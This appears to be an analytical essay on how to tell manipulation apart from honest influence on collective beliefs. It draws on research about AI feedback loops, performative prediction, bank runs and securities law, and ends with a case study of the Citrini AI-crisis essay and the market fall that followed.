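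In the less divided population, both versions of the AI bring people slightly closer to 100. In the more divided one, the fast AI more than doubles the error compared with no AI. The larger group adopts nearly everything the AI tells it, while the smaller group hardly listens to the AI or to outsiders. The fast AI keeps retraining on a mixture of the two groups, and because only the larger group moves, it pulls that group towards 80. The slow AI stays near its first answer of 98, which it formed before people had influenced each other.

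Someone who knew exactly how divided the population was could choose better training weights. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that developers don't know this, or how much each group relies on the AI, so the researchers look for weights that beat having no AI across a range of conditions. Their limit on how fast the AI can update is a threshold for k, below which no meaningful range of weights beats having no AI across those conditions.

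Overrepresenting one group in an AI's training can make people's judgement less accurate, even when everyone relies on the AI equally. If one group is twice as large as the other, giving the larger group more than 80% of the training weight always leaves people further from the best estimate than they would be without AI. Favouring the smaller group doesn't reliably fix this. When people rely on the AI lightly, favouring the smaller group helps if the groups are moderately divided, but it overcorrects if they mix freely and fails if they hardly mix.

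The paper also compares one global AI with several local ones. Suppose hospital staff know first-hand about an outbreak, factory workers know first-hand about coming layoffs, and a separate local system learns about each topic from the group that knows it. In the model, people end up better informed on both topics than without AI, however fast the systems update. If a single global system replaces the local ones and uses the same training weights for every topic, people become worse informed about at least one topic, because weights that favour hospital staff, for example, suit the outbreak but not the layoffs.

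The result depends on developers knowing which group is informed, and on that group relying most on its own system. It is not guaranteed for a local system trained on a badly informed community. The theoretical model has not yet been supported by data, but it can help identify what to check when accuracy falls and nobody seems to have lied, such as how often a developer retrains its AI system on public writing and how much of that writing repeats the system's earlier answers.

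In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) study whether errors in such a loop die out or grow. Suppose sharing among people makes errors 1.5 times as large at each step, and people get half of their information from AI. In their basic model, the errors die out if people catch 30% of them at each step. If people catch only 10%, the errors keep growing, even without anyone manipulating the information.

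### When the traders have the answer but the price does not

A group can also fail to use what its members already know. The trading experiment by Galanis is a good test of this because the AI agents' combined private information always contained the full answer. In the hardest set-up, where the median price was no better than a coin toss, the contract paid 1 only if exactly two of three yes-or-no facts were "yes". Each of the three agents could see only two of the facts. All three facts were "yes", so the contract was worth nothing.

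Perfect reasoners would work this out in three trades:

- Agent 1 sees two yeses. The contract pays only if the hidden fact is "no", so a fair price is 0.5.
- Agent 2 learns from that price that the two facts agent 1 saw were not both "no". Agent 2 also sees two yeses and still can't tell, so the price stays at 0.5.
- Agent 3 also sees two yeses, but can reason about agent 2. If the fact hidden from agent 3 were "no", agent 2 would have seen that "no", deduced that the other two facts were "yes", and bought until the price reached 1. Agent 2 did not, so all three facts are "yes" and the price should drop to 0.

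The decisive clue is the absence of a purchase. Most people also fail to reason this deeply about what others know, usually managing no more than two steps.

Letting the agents post comments did not make prices more accurate, and neither did more rounds of trading. The agents shared little in those comments. In 99% of the markets, their public messages were, on average, much shorter than their private notes and differed from them in content. When Galanis told agents how earlier markets had turned out, they revealed even less in their messages, and prices did not become more accurate.

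The starting price made little difference on average but did matter in the hardest set-up. This is worrying for anyone trying to detect manipulation, because an arbitrary number can continue to have an influence when traders can't correct for it by reasoning.

How wrong a price is also matters. Galanis scored each market by the negative logarithm of the price it gave to the correct outcome. Lower scores are better. A price of 0.5 scores 0.69, and a price of 0.02 scores 3.9. In the hardest set-up, the newer models were confidently wrong less often, and a test that only counted right and wrong answers would miss that improvement.

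### Lies that help and honest news that hurts

Even a perfect measure of accuracy cannot show whether anyone manipulated the group. Fischel and Ross argued that honest and manipulative trades look the same in the trading record, and outcomes can be just as ambiguous.

Suppose 40 of 100 companies like the battery maker will win a contract. As before, each share is worth $50 with the contract and $20 without it, and investors who know nothing more pay $32. Genuine notes about refitted factories turn up at 36 of the companies, 24 of which will win. Investors then pay $40 for those shares and $27.50 for the rest. The table compares the genuine notes with two kinds of fake praise that also raise a share's price to $40. The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

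| What investors see | Typical error in the price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $14.70 |
| Genuine notes at 36 companies | $13.42 |
| Fake praise at all 100 companies | $16.73 |
| Fake praise only at the 40 companies that the operator secretly knows will win | $11.24 |

Honest news makes prices more accurate overall, but for 12 of the companies with a genuine note, it raises the price just before another company wins the contract. Indiscriminate lying moves the price in the right direction for the 40 companies that win contracts, even though it makes prices less accurate overall. Someone judging by a single company could therefore easily mistake an honest source for a dishonest one, but a long record would tell them apart.

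Checking accuracy would not reveal the operator in the last row, whose lies produce the most accurate prices in the table. The operator has real information and passes some of it on, but investors think it comes from customers and can't check the true source. If the operator ever has a reason to praise a company that will lose, investors will have no way to protect themselves.

Poor accuracy doesn't prove wrongdoing either. An honest adviser may have had bad evidence, and a fair chatbot's users may all have made the same mistake. But the outcome test does measure damage, so a regulator can use it to find that a fast-updating AI system is making its users worse informed and needs changing, whether or not anyone is to blame.

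The test also needs a correct answer to compare the group's judgement with. There may be none when people disagree about whether a tax is fair, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Landemore's point that on some questions the truth never becomes certain. The correct answer also must not depend on what the group believes, as it does when a rumour that a bank will fail causes it to fail.

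## Expectations that change the outcome they predict

A bank has 100 depositors with $1,000 each. It keeps $39,000 in cash and has lent out the rest, so it survives if fewer than 40 people withdraw at once. Its loans are sound. Then someone posts, without evidence, that the bank is about to fail, and 45 people try to withdraw their money. The bank pays the first 39 and closes.

Anyone who checks the post against what happened will record a correct forecast, because the bank failed. If only 35 people had acted on the post, the bank would have survived and the forecast would have been wrong. The forecast had no evidence behind it in either case, so the outcome shows only whether enough people acted on the post.

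### How a false belief comes true

In sociology, a self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the belief true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) introduced the term with the story of an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank was solvent, meaning that it owned more than it owed, until depositors believed a rumour that it wasn't and withdrew their money. Merton warned that the prophet would then cite "the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along.

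The depositors can have good reason to withdraw even if they doubt the rumour. Biggs (2011) points out in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that people lose little by withdrawing unnecessarily but can lose all their money by staying in a bank that fails. If a trip to the bank takes $5 worth of someone's time and a failure would wipe out their $1,000, they should go whenever the chance of failure is above 0.5%, so even someone who thinks the rumour is 99% likely to be false should withdraw.

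Biggs separates beliefs that create an outcome from beliefs that reflect it by asking whether a different belief would have changed the outcome. History sometimes provides the evidence, as in Merton's main example. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they broke strikes, and exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs other than strikebreaking. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreaking almost disappeared.

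Real banks were sturdier than Merton's. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual US banks between 1863 and 1934, most of which did not end in failure. The newspapers blamed 53 of the runs on misinformation or confusion, and only 11% of those led to failure, mainly at weak or fraudulent banks. When a run of any kind hit a bank in the weakest tenth, the chance of failure was 59%. Strong banks survived because their owners put in cash, other banks lent to them, or they suspended withdrawals while examiners checked their books.

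So the limit of 40 withdrawals is less rigid in practice than in the example, and a bank that fails after a warning may well have been failing before the warning. But 53 runs is a small sample, and all of them happened when depositors had to queue.

### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because publishing a forecast would change the economy. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a forecaster can in principle allow for this effect. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts.

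Suppose a forecaster predicts how many depositors will withdraw tomorrow. Eight need cash whatever happens, and every two predicted withdrawals frighten one more person into going:

actual withdrawals = 8 + 0.5 × published forecast

If the forecaster publishes nothing, 8 people withdraw. Publishing a forecast of 8 leads 12 people to withdraw, which makes the forecast wrong. But if the forecaster publishes 16, exactly 16 people withdraw.

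*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the general argument with a drawing of a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there the outcome equals the forecast.

This can fail if the line has a break. Suppose the government rescues the bank whenever the published forecast reaches 40. If the forecast is below 40, 60 people withdraw. If it is 40 or above, only five do, so no number the forecaster could publish would come true. A forecast of 40 is self-defeating because it prompts the rescue that makes it look like a false alarm.

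Even when a correct public forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster must know how far people will believe the announcement. If it takes four predicted withdrawals, rather than two, to frighten one person, a forecast of 16 withdrawals leads to only 12. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in his model of an uncertain economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

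### Why a good record may be worth little

Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which predictions change what people do, their behaviour becomes new data, and developers retrain the model on it. In the bank example, the model publishes a prediction of 8 withdrawals, and 12 follow. After retraining, it publishes 12, and 14 follow. Further rounds bring both numbers closer to 16. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that retraining settles like this under certain conditions, mainly that people don't respond too strongly to the predictions.

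They compare the resting point to an echo chamber. The data collected there never contradict the model, although a different model might have led to a better result.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that an algorithm can always find calibrated predictions, however they affect the outcome. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The proof covers cases with a break because the algorithm can choose between forecasts at random. In the government rescue example, a forecaster could publish 39 for five banks out of eight and 40 for the other three. The forecasts and the withdrawals would both average 39.4, but every forecast would miss by at least 21.

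Perdomo also proved that predictions can pass far stricter tests of calibration and still explain none of the differences between outcomes. Suppose 90 of 100 banks are sound and ten are insolvent, but a rating company gives every bank a 50% chance of failing. Depositors panic at all of them, and 50 banks close at random, including about 45 sound ones. The ratings are perfectly calibrated, and nobody studying the failures afterwards could find a better forecast than 50%. But if the company had published 0% for the sound banks and 100% for the insolvent ones, only the ten insolvent banks might have failed, and those ratings would have been perfectly calibrated too.

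Influence can also hide part of a forecaster's error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), which formalises the idea that experts should not use predictions to manipulate the world, offers a simple model:

new chance = w × forecast + (1 − w) × old chance

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the forecast's influence. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing and a forecaster announces 60%. If w is 0.5, the announcement closes half the gap and the chance rises to 35%. The forecast was 50 points above the original chance, but a long record of such cases would show an error of only 25 points. If w is 0.8, the chance rises to 50% and the apparent error shrinks to 10 points, so the same forecast looks more accurate when the forecaster has more influence.

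The same paper models the opposite case, in which a very confident election forecast persuades the favourite's supporters that they don't need to vote. By its formula, announcing a 95% chance of victory cuts the favourite's true chance from 90% to about 58%, so a forecaster who was nearly right before the announcement would look badly overconfident.

### Why people lean on what others can see

A forecast has more influence when people know that everyone else has seen it. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, explain this without assuming that anyone is irrational. In their model, people want their estimates to be close to the truth and also close to other people's, much as an investor cares both what a share is worth and what others will pay for it. Each person has some private information and sees one public forecast, which gets this share of the weight:

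weight on the public forecast = p / (p + q(1 − r))

The precision of the public forecast is p, and that of each person's private information is q (precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error). The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching each other. When the two sources are equally precise, people give each half the weight if r is 0, but give the public forecast 80% of the weight if r is 0.75.

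Suppose the battery maker's shares are really worth $30 and investors' own research is right on average, but a widely read AI forecast puts them at $50. If investors gave the forecast and their own research equal weight, their average estimate would be $40, but if they gave the forecast 80% of the weight, it would be $46.

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found more generally that people who gain by acting alike respond more strongly to public information, which makes the economy as a whole more volatile. This stronger response depends on people knowing that others have the same information. If a million people get the same answer from a chatbot and each takes it for personal advice, they will all share its error, but they will have no reason to give the answer extra weight.

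### When accurate predictions make people more alike

Better predictions would reduce these errors, but they may still change what people think. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* describes a loop like the one Acemoglu and colleagues model, in which a platform learns from opinions that its predictions have influenced. Even perfectly accurate predictions make opinions more alike, and they can produce consensus in networks where older models without a platform predict lasting disagreement.

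One reason is that the platform uses one person's choices to make recommendations to strangers. If someone looks at five products online and buys a laptop, a person across the world who views the same five may get a recommendation for that laptop.

A much simpler invented case shows how predictions can be accurate on average and still pull people's views together. Two people who never meet hold views of 20 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. The platform can't tell them apart, so it predicts 50 for both, which is their average. Each then moves a fifth of the way towards the prediction, to 26 and 74. The average is still 50, so the platform predicts 50 again, and after ten rounds their views are about 47 and 53. Neither has learned anything about the subject, so their agreement is no evidence that 50 is a sensible view.

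In markets, Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, combine shared AI signals with feedback and growing dependence on AI. AI traders' predictions not only share errors but can also affect what a company is really worth, for instance if a low share price makes it harder to raise money. The strength of the loop is

feedback = (share of investors using AI × similarity of their signals × effect of predictions on real value) / effect of trading on the price

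and the model multiplies the worst losses by 1 / (1 − feedback). With feedback of 0.35, a loss of $1 causes a further loss of 35 cents, which causes another of about 12 cents, and so on to a total of $1.54. Meng and Chen put the feedback between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make the worst losses 18–54% larger. If predictions had no effect on real value, feedback would be zero. Shared signals would still make prices more volatile, but they would not amplify losses in this way.

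The problem is hard to reverse because investors who have relied on AI for years get worse at judging for themselves. Returning to human judgement then becomes less attractive just when it would help.

The percentages are tentative. Meng and Chen estimated AI use partly from how similar investment managers' holdings had become, and holdings can become similar for other reasons. They also acknowledge that establishing how predictions affect real value would require an outside event that disrupted the predictions.

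### What to ask when a forecast comes true

None of this research supplies a test for manipulation, but it suggests what to look for when the outcome can't settle the matter.

**Was the claim supported by evidence available before its release?** An investigator should establish what the source knew when it published the claim and ignore everything that came later, including whether the prediction came true. The baseless post about the bank fails this test even though the bank closed. A warning from an analyst who had found large hidden losses in the bank's accounts would pass, even if it led the owners to put in enough cash to save the bank.

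**Would the bank have failed without the warning?** The bank's condition before the warning is the best guide. If its books were strong, the warning is a more plausible cause of the failure. If they were weak, the bank would probably have failed later anyway. *Bank Failures* (Correia and colleagues, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) argues that a run can decide when and how an insolvent bank fails without being the root cause. US bank examiners blamed runs or a shortage of cash in fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 historical failures.

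An experiment gives a more direct answer when an operator can withhold a prediction from some people at random. Biggs describes one in which researchers reversed the popularity rankings shown to visitors on a music website. The least popular songs gained downloads and the most popular lost them, but the best songs gradually recovered. Beliefs about popularity had a large effect but didn't completely override quality.

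**Did the source choose among several possible outcomes for its own benefit?** Suppose depositors copy each other, so a forecast of few withdrawals calms them and a forecast of many frightens them.

| Published forecast of withdrawals | Actual withdrawals |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 80 |
| 90 | 90 |

A forecast of 10, 50 or 90 would come true if published, but the bank survives only if the forecaster publishes 10. A forecaster who has bet against the bank's shares could publish 90, be exactly right and profit. Judging by Palacio-Vera's model, forecasts deserve the most suspicion when people do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, because a credible forecaster can then make a prediction correct by publishing it. There is much less room for this when people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a predicted traffic jam.

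An honest forecaster may also have to choose between forecasts, since even saying nothing affects what depositors do. The investigator should therefore find out which other forecasts would have come true if published, whether the source knew about them, and what it stood to gain from the one it chose.

With an AI system, there may be no such knowledge to find. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can become more accurate by learning more about people or by making them more predictable. Training for accuracy rewards both. If the model's predictions become much less accurate when the operator keeps them private, their accuracy probably depended on influencing people.

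### Whether an accurate source should hold back

Now suppose the bank really is insolvent. It owes depositors $100,000, but its cash and loans are worth only $75,000. An analyst with no stake in the bank works this out from the bank's accounts and publishes the calculation. Again, 45 people rush to withdraw, and the bank pays 39 of them before closing. The warning triggered the failure, but it was true, and anyone could check the reasoning. Calling it manipulation would make it almost impossible to warn people about a weak bank.

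It still did some harm. The 39 people at the front of the queue got all their money, leaving $36,000 for the other 61, or about $590 each. If a regulator had closed the bank before anyone withdrew, all 100 depositors would have received $750. That is a good reason to tell the regulator first. But if the regulator does nothing while the bank loses another $20,000, an equal share falls to $550, and new customers may have deposited money in the meantime.

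Economists disagree about the broader case for silence. Morris and Shin suggest that when people are already well informed, officials should not publish more unless their information is very precise, because people will overreact to any error in it. They mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought errors in the monthly ones were making markets too volatile. Svensson (2005), in a reply titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that their model favours transparency. Hellwig found that public announcements always leave people better off in a different model, where companies with different information set prices.

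Under Morris and Shin's formulas, either view can be right, depending on how precise the forecast is. If r is 0.75, a public forecast a tenth as precise as people's private information makes their average squared error 33% larger than it would be with no forecast. A forecast as precise as their private information makes the error 32% smaller, even though they give the forecast too much weight. A forecast half as precise as their private information leaves the error unchanged. The case for holding back a forecast is therefore strongest for rough guesses, such as a chatbot's guess about a bank on which it has little information, and weak for the analyst's calculation.

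The model doesn't account for the unfairness of a queue, so it doesn't determine how long the analyst should give the regulator. A short delay seems defensible, as long as the analyst doesn't use it to withdraw their own $1,000.

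## Reaching a verdict when the checks disagree

Suppose an investigator runs every check on the fake customers who praised the battery maker, then counts the results. The posts contained nothing false about the contract and pressured no one. The carmaker awarded the contract a week later, so the price had moved in the right direction. The operator passes several checks and fails only one, because the accounts were fake. Going by the count would clear an operator who had tricked investors into paying $40.

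Counting how many checks pass doesn't work, because the accuracy check tests whether beliefs improved, while the others test how people were influenced. Neither securities law nor persuasion research supplies a formula for combining them, but the definition of manipulation suggests keeping the accuracy result separate. If someone deceived people, bypassed their reasoning or faked a signal, the influence was manipulation, even if the price became more accurate. If nobody did any of these things, a less accurate belief means there was distortion without manipulation, and a more accurate one means people probably learned something. Often it is too early to judge accuracy, and the result should be recorded as "not yet known".

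### Four questions about a practice

Calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether the law should punish it. Fox and colleagues propose four questions for deciding whether US securities law should prohibit a trading strategy as manipulation, and they require a yes to all of them:

1. Can we distinguish the strategy, at least in principle, from clearly acceptable trading, and does it harm society?
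2. Does it plausibly fit the dictionary meaning of "manipulation"?
3. Can a trader expect to profit from it, in circumstances common enough to cause concern?
4. Is there a practical way to ban it that does more good than harm, counting the useful trades that people would avoid for fear of a wrong accusation?

The answer to the first question is no for an investor who buys battery shares after finding the note about the carmaker's factory. All four answers are yes for someone who runs fake customer accounts and sells shares as the price rises, because the conduct is distinctive, harmful and profitable, and a ban would deter hardly any honest customers.

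An investigator who wants to recommend a penalty needs both the questions, which help judge a kind of conduct, and the checks, which help judge a single event. Fox and colleagues wrote the questions for stock trading. The third question needs rewording for politics, because someone who manipulates voters may want power rather than money.

### Why most alarms can be false

The fourth question depends on how often investigators accuse the wrong person. Suppose 50 of 1,000 shifts in expectations are manipulative, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The test would flag 140 shifts, and 95 of them would not be manipulative.

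| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 manipulative shifts | 45 | 5 |
| 950 other shifts | 95 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct, because innocent shifts outnumber manipulative ones 19 to 1 and the test is wrong about one in ten of each kind. A clean result deserves much more trust, since only five of the 860 unflagged shifts are manipulative.

Software that detects AI-written text has the same weakness. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* treats a detector's false positive and false negative rates as the two statistics anyone must consider before using it. Even a correct detection would show only that AI wrote the text.

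Extra checks can make verdicts more or less accurate. Suppose an investigator runs seven independent checks, each of which flags 10% of innocent shifts, and treats any flag as proof of manipulation. An innocent shift then has a 52% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.9⁷), which produces nearly 500 false alarms. If the investigator instead runs a second independent test on the 140 flagged shifts and keeps only those that fail again, about 40 manipulative shifts and 10 innocent ones remain, so 81% of the accusations are correct. But the second test adds nothing if both tests respond to the same feature, such as identical wording.

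One proven deception is therefore enough for a verdict of manipulation, but one suspicious result is not proof of deception.

How sure an investigator needs to be depends on what happens next. Acting is worthwhile when

probability of manipulation > F / (F + M)

where F is the harm done by acting against an innocent person and M is the harm done by leaving a manipulator alone. If wrongly fining someone is nine times as bad as letting a manipulator go, a fine needs a probability above 90%. If a needless request for trading records does only a quarter as much harm as missing a manipulator, the request needs only 20%. A 32% alarm would justify asking for the records but come nowhere near justifying the fine.

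### Who should have to prove it

Fox and colleagues would ban three practices and require different proof for each. They would sanction a trader who had no outside interest in the price only on proof that, when buying, the trader had good reason to expect the purchases to raise the price more than the sales would lower it. Without that requirement, the law would discourage investors who do their research, buy an undervalued share and sell after its price rises.

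If a trader has an outside interest that depends on the price, one proposal would require proof of that interest and of a purchase just before the price that determines its payoff was set, since traders rarely have an innocent reason to buy then. The proposal would also punish anyone who makes a materially false statement about a company and trades on the result, mainly because the prospect of such schemes makes markets less liquid.

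These rules rest on inferring a trader's purpose by elimination. People buy and sell shares because they have done research, want to invest their savings, need cash or make a living by supplying liquidity. If none of these reasons explains a trade, and the trader still expected to profit, they must have expected to do so by moving the price. Fox and colleagues see no social value in such a trade.

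A trade is suspect if its only purpose is to move a price. This reasoning doesn't work in politics, where giving a speech only to move opinion is ordinary campaigning. An investigator there can't infer manipulation from the absence of any other purpose, so whoever alleges it should have to prove a specific deception.

There are other reasons to require stronger proof for political accusations. Governments have a stake in what voters believe about them, and wrongly punishing one critic makes others less willing to speak. It may also be impossible to say which belief was accurate. American defamation law already requires stronger proof in a similar setting. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues over a false statement about official conduct has had to show, with convincing clarity, that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A plaintiff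 in an ordinary civil securities fraud case must also prove intent or recklessness, but only has to show that it was more likely than not.

The difference should be smaller when the deception concerns identity. A platform can ask whether 1,000 accounts belong to 1,000 people without judging their opinions, and the operator is best placed to answer. It seems fair to make the operator produce some evidence once the platform has good grounds for suspicion. But dissidents may have reason to hide their names, so the platform should be able to confirm that an account belongs to a separate person without publishing that person's name or giving it to a government.

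### The Citrini essay

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo about AI dated June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The day after publication, US stocks fell.

In the story, AI improves, and companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. The workers spend less, so the companies that sold to them cut jobs too. Software firms default on loans from private funds, and the losses reach life insurers that invested in those loans. By the end, the $13 trillion mortgage market is at risk because borrowers with excellent credit have lost the incomes they borrowed against.

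The essay was about AI, but it is not known whether AI also helped write it. The authors credit Alap Shah, an investor, with the idea and Sam Koppelman with help on proofreading. They mention no AI tools, but writers often use them without saying so. The answer would change little, because Citrini put its own name to the text, so readers knew who was responsible for it.

### What moved on February 23

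The S&P 500 fell 1% on the Monday, the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7% and the Nasdaq composite 1.1% (Choe, 2026, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*). A fund that tracks software companies lost 5% (Gouws, 2026, *Technology is rain*). The table shows some of the larger falls, using figures from Choe, Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* and Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026).

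| Company | Fall | In the essay? | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | No | Anthropic said its AI could modernise COBOL, an old programming language central to part of IBM's business |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | No | Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Yes | Blue Owl, another private lender, had restricted withdrawals |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Yes | |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | |
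| Ares | 7.0% | No | Blue Owl's restrictions |
| Mastercard | 5.8% | Yes | |
| Visa | 4.5% | Yes | |

President Trump had also announced on the Saturday that he was raising new tariffs from 10% to 15%. Choe's market report listed the tariffs first and described investors selling shares in companies that AI might undercut, but did not mention Citrini. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) raised the possibility that a made-up story had, for the first time, helped push the market down.

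The timing is inconclusive. According to Gouws, the essay had tens of millions of views on X before the market opened. Yet early that morning, S&P 500 futures were down only 0.22%, which Edwards (2026), in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up*, attributed to tariffs. According to Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood*, the index opened roughly flat and rose briefly before fears about AI spread from software to financial stocks. Investors may have taken the essay seriously only once they saw others selling, or the COBOL news may have started the selling. Comparing minute-by-minute prices with the time of each announcement would help to distinguish between these explanations.

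The fall in payment stocks is the best evidence that the essay had an effect. Tariffs affect the whole market, but even if American Express normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market (an invented figure), an event study would leave 6 points of its 7.2% loss unexplained. *Stock Market Update* attributed the fall in payment stocks to fears that AI would reduce spending by high earners, which is the essay's argument. GoLocalProv's *U.S.: Dow Plummets, It May Have Been Caused By One AI Warning* quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as saying that many companies the essay named fell sharply, including DoorDash, ServiceNow and Blackstone.

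IBM's fall supports the opposite conclusion. *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that IBM had its worst day since 2000, but the essay does not mention IBM, and the company had bad news of its own. Comparing named companies with unnamed ones doesn't help much either. KKR fell only 1.9 points more than Ares, but the argument about private lending applies to Ares too, so we can't use Ares to estimate what would have happened without the essay.

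The essay probably contributed to the falls in payment and private lending stocks, but its share of the fall in the whole index is unknown.

### Whether the scenario gave investors a reason to sell

Two days after the essay came out, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Flight points out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that daily use of AI at work was roughly stable. He also argues that replacing office workers would require far more computing power. The added demand would make computing more expensive, and companies would stop replacing people once a machine cost more than a worker.

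His most ambitious argument is that, as a matter of accounting, AI can't raise output while total demand collapses, because consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise with measured output. This counts against the essay's phrase "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. It counts less against the essay's plot, in which spending on AI rises early on and real output is shrinking by the second quarter of 2027, so demand and output fall together.

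The economist Paul Krugman addresses the central question more directly in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He thinks AI could cause a recession only if the people and firms it hurt had so much debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, and he sees no evidence of that. Citrini tries to identify such debt in a chain of software loans and mortgages. Investors can examine how much those borrowers owe and how many could keep paying on half their income.

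*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a partial defence of the scenario. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, which the economist Robert Allen named the Engels' pause. This precedent supports the idea that workers can miss out on a boom, but not that the boom then collapses.

Krugman also objects that the essay contained no new facts. The price reaction could still have been rational, because people can have all the facts and fail to combine them, as the AI traders did in Galanis's hardest market. An investor who knew about software loans and about life insurers might never have connected the two.

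Even if the essay caused the whole fall in the S&P 500, which is unlikely, investors needed to become only slightly more confident in its story. In the essay, the index peaks near 8,000 and then loses 38%, which would leave it at about 4,960. That is 1,950 points below its close of 6,910 on the Friday before publication. Leaving aside interest and dividends, investors who became four percentage points more confident of that outcome should have taken about 78 points off the index (0.04 × 1,950), and it fell 72.

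### Running the other checks

The preface contains an early disclaimer, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." The piece ends with a reminder that it is still February 2026 and that some of the scenarios certainly won't happen. The text in between mixes real history with invented headlines about real companies, attributed to Bloomberg, the *Financial Times* and others. The account of Zendesk, a software company, begins with its 2022 buyout and $5 billion loan and ends with an imaginary default in 2027.

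The future dates make the fiction obvious to anyone who reads the whole essay, but summaries can omit them. Lichtenberg describes the essay as insisting that software and consulting jobs "are currently collapsing", but the sharp fall in job postings is an invented headline from late 2026.

The piece did not state how likely its scenario was. Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), which covers a podcast interview with Citrini's founder six days later, gives a figure of 10–15%. Some investors would probably have sold less if they had known this. But calling the piece a scenario did not imply a higher probability, so the omission looks more like a weakness than a half-truth.

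There is little sign of pressure. The story of a product manager who loses a $180,000 job and ends up driving for Uber is dramatic, but it illustrates an argument, and readers could follow each step and reject it, as Flight did. Citrini told investors that they "still have time" to examine their portfolios, which is the opposite of false urgency. Lichtenberg writes of "hysteria" that Citrini "attempted to incite", but gives no evidence of that intention.

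The check on the source leaves the largest gap, because the essay does not state whether its authors held positions in the companies it named. *Atoms vs Bits* (Citrini Research, 2026), published on February 11, had argued that money was moving out of software and into physical goods, and recommended companies that would benefit. Anyone who had read that post knew the firm's general view, but most of the essay's new readers had probably never heard of the post. The firm also publishes a model portfolio, but that doesn't show what the authors themselves owned. The missing disclosure is a reason to ask about their positions, but not evidence that they had bet on a fall.

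Citadel Securities deserves the same question, since it makes its living by trading shares.

As for the voices, the essay's known author was a single firm. Gouws describes worried office workers passing the essay around on WhatsApp. Each share was evidence that somebody found it interesting or frightening, but even a million shares would not have made the scenario more likely, because they all had the same source.

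It is too early to judge whether the Citrini scenario is accurate. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* describes a prediction market that will count the scenario as having happened if at least three of five conditions are met before July 2028, including unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. Even once the market settles, the essay may have influenced the result. In the story, falling share prices push software companies to cut staff, and real companies might respond to a real fall in the same way. A reader who described working in big tech commented beneath the essay that a customer who seems to believe AI can replace a software supplier can demand a discount, whether or not the belief is true.

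On the public evidence, the essay was not manipulation. It was an openly labelled argument that may have informed investors or frightened them into a mistake. An undisclosed bet by the authors could change that verdict.

### Changing one fact at a time

If Citrini had left out the warning in the preface and the reminder at the end, a reader of the whole essay would still hardly have been deceived, because the memo carried a date two years in the future. The verdict changes only if the future dates are removed too. An undated post announcing that Zendesk had missed its debt covenants, credited to the *Financial Times*, would be a false report about a real company. Cropping the headline carelessly would be the United Airlines mistake in reverse, with a future event mistaken for a current one, while cropping it to move a price would be manipulation.

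**A hidden short position would change the verdict, even if every word about AI stayed the same.** In an invented example, the authors bet $10 million against the software fund before publishing, close the bet after its 5% fall, and make $500,000 before costs. Under the European rule on hidden positions, profiting from the essay's effect on prices without disclosing the conflict would count as manipulation. In the United States, prosecutors would look for a plan to exit quickly, as they did in *United States v. Left*, and for a statement that hiding the bet made misleading. One candidate is the preface's statement that "the sole intent of this piece is modeling a scenario".

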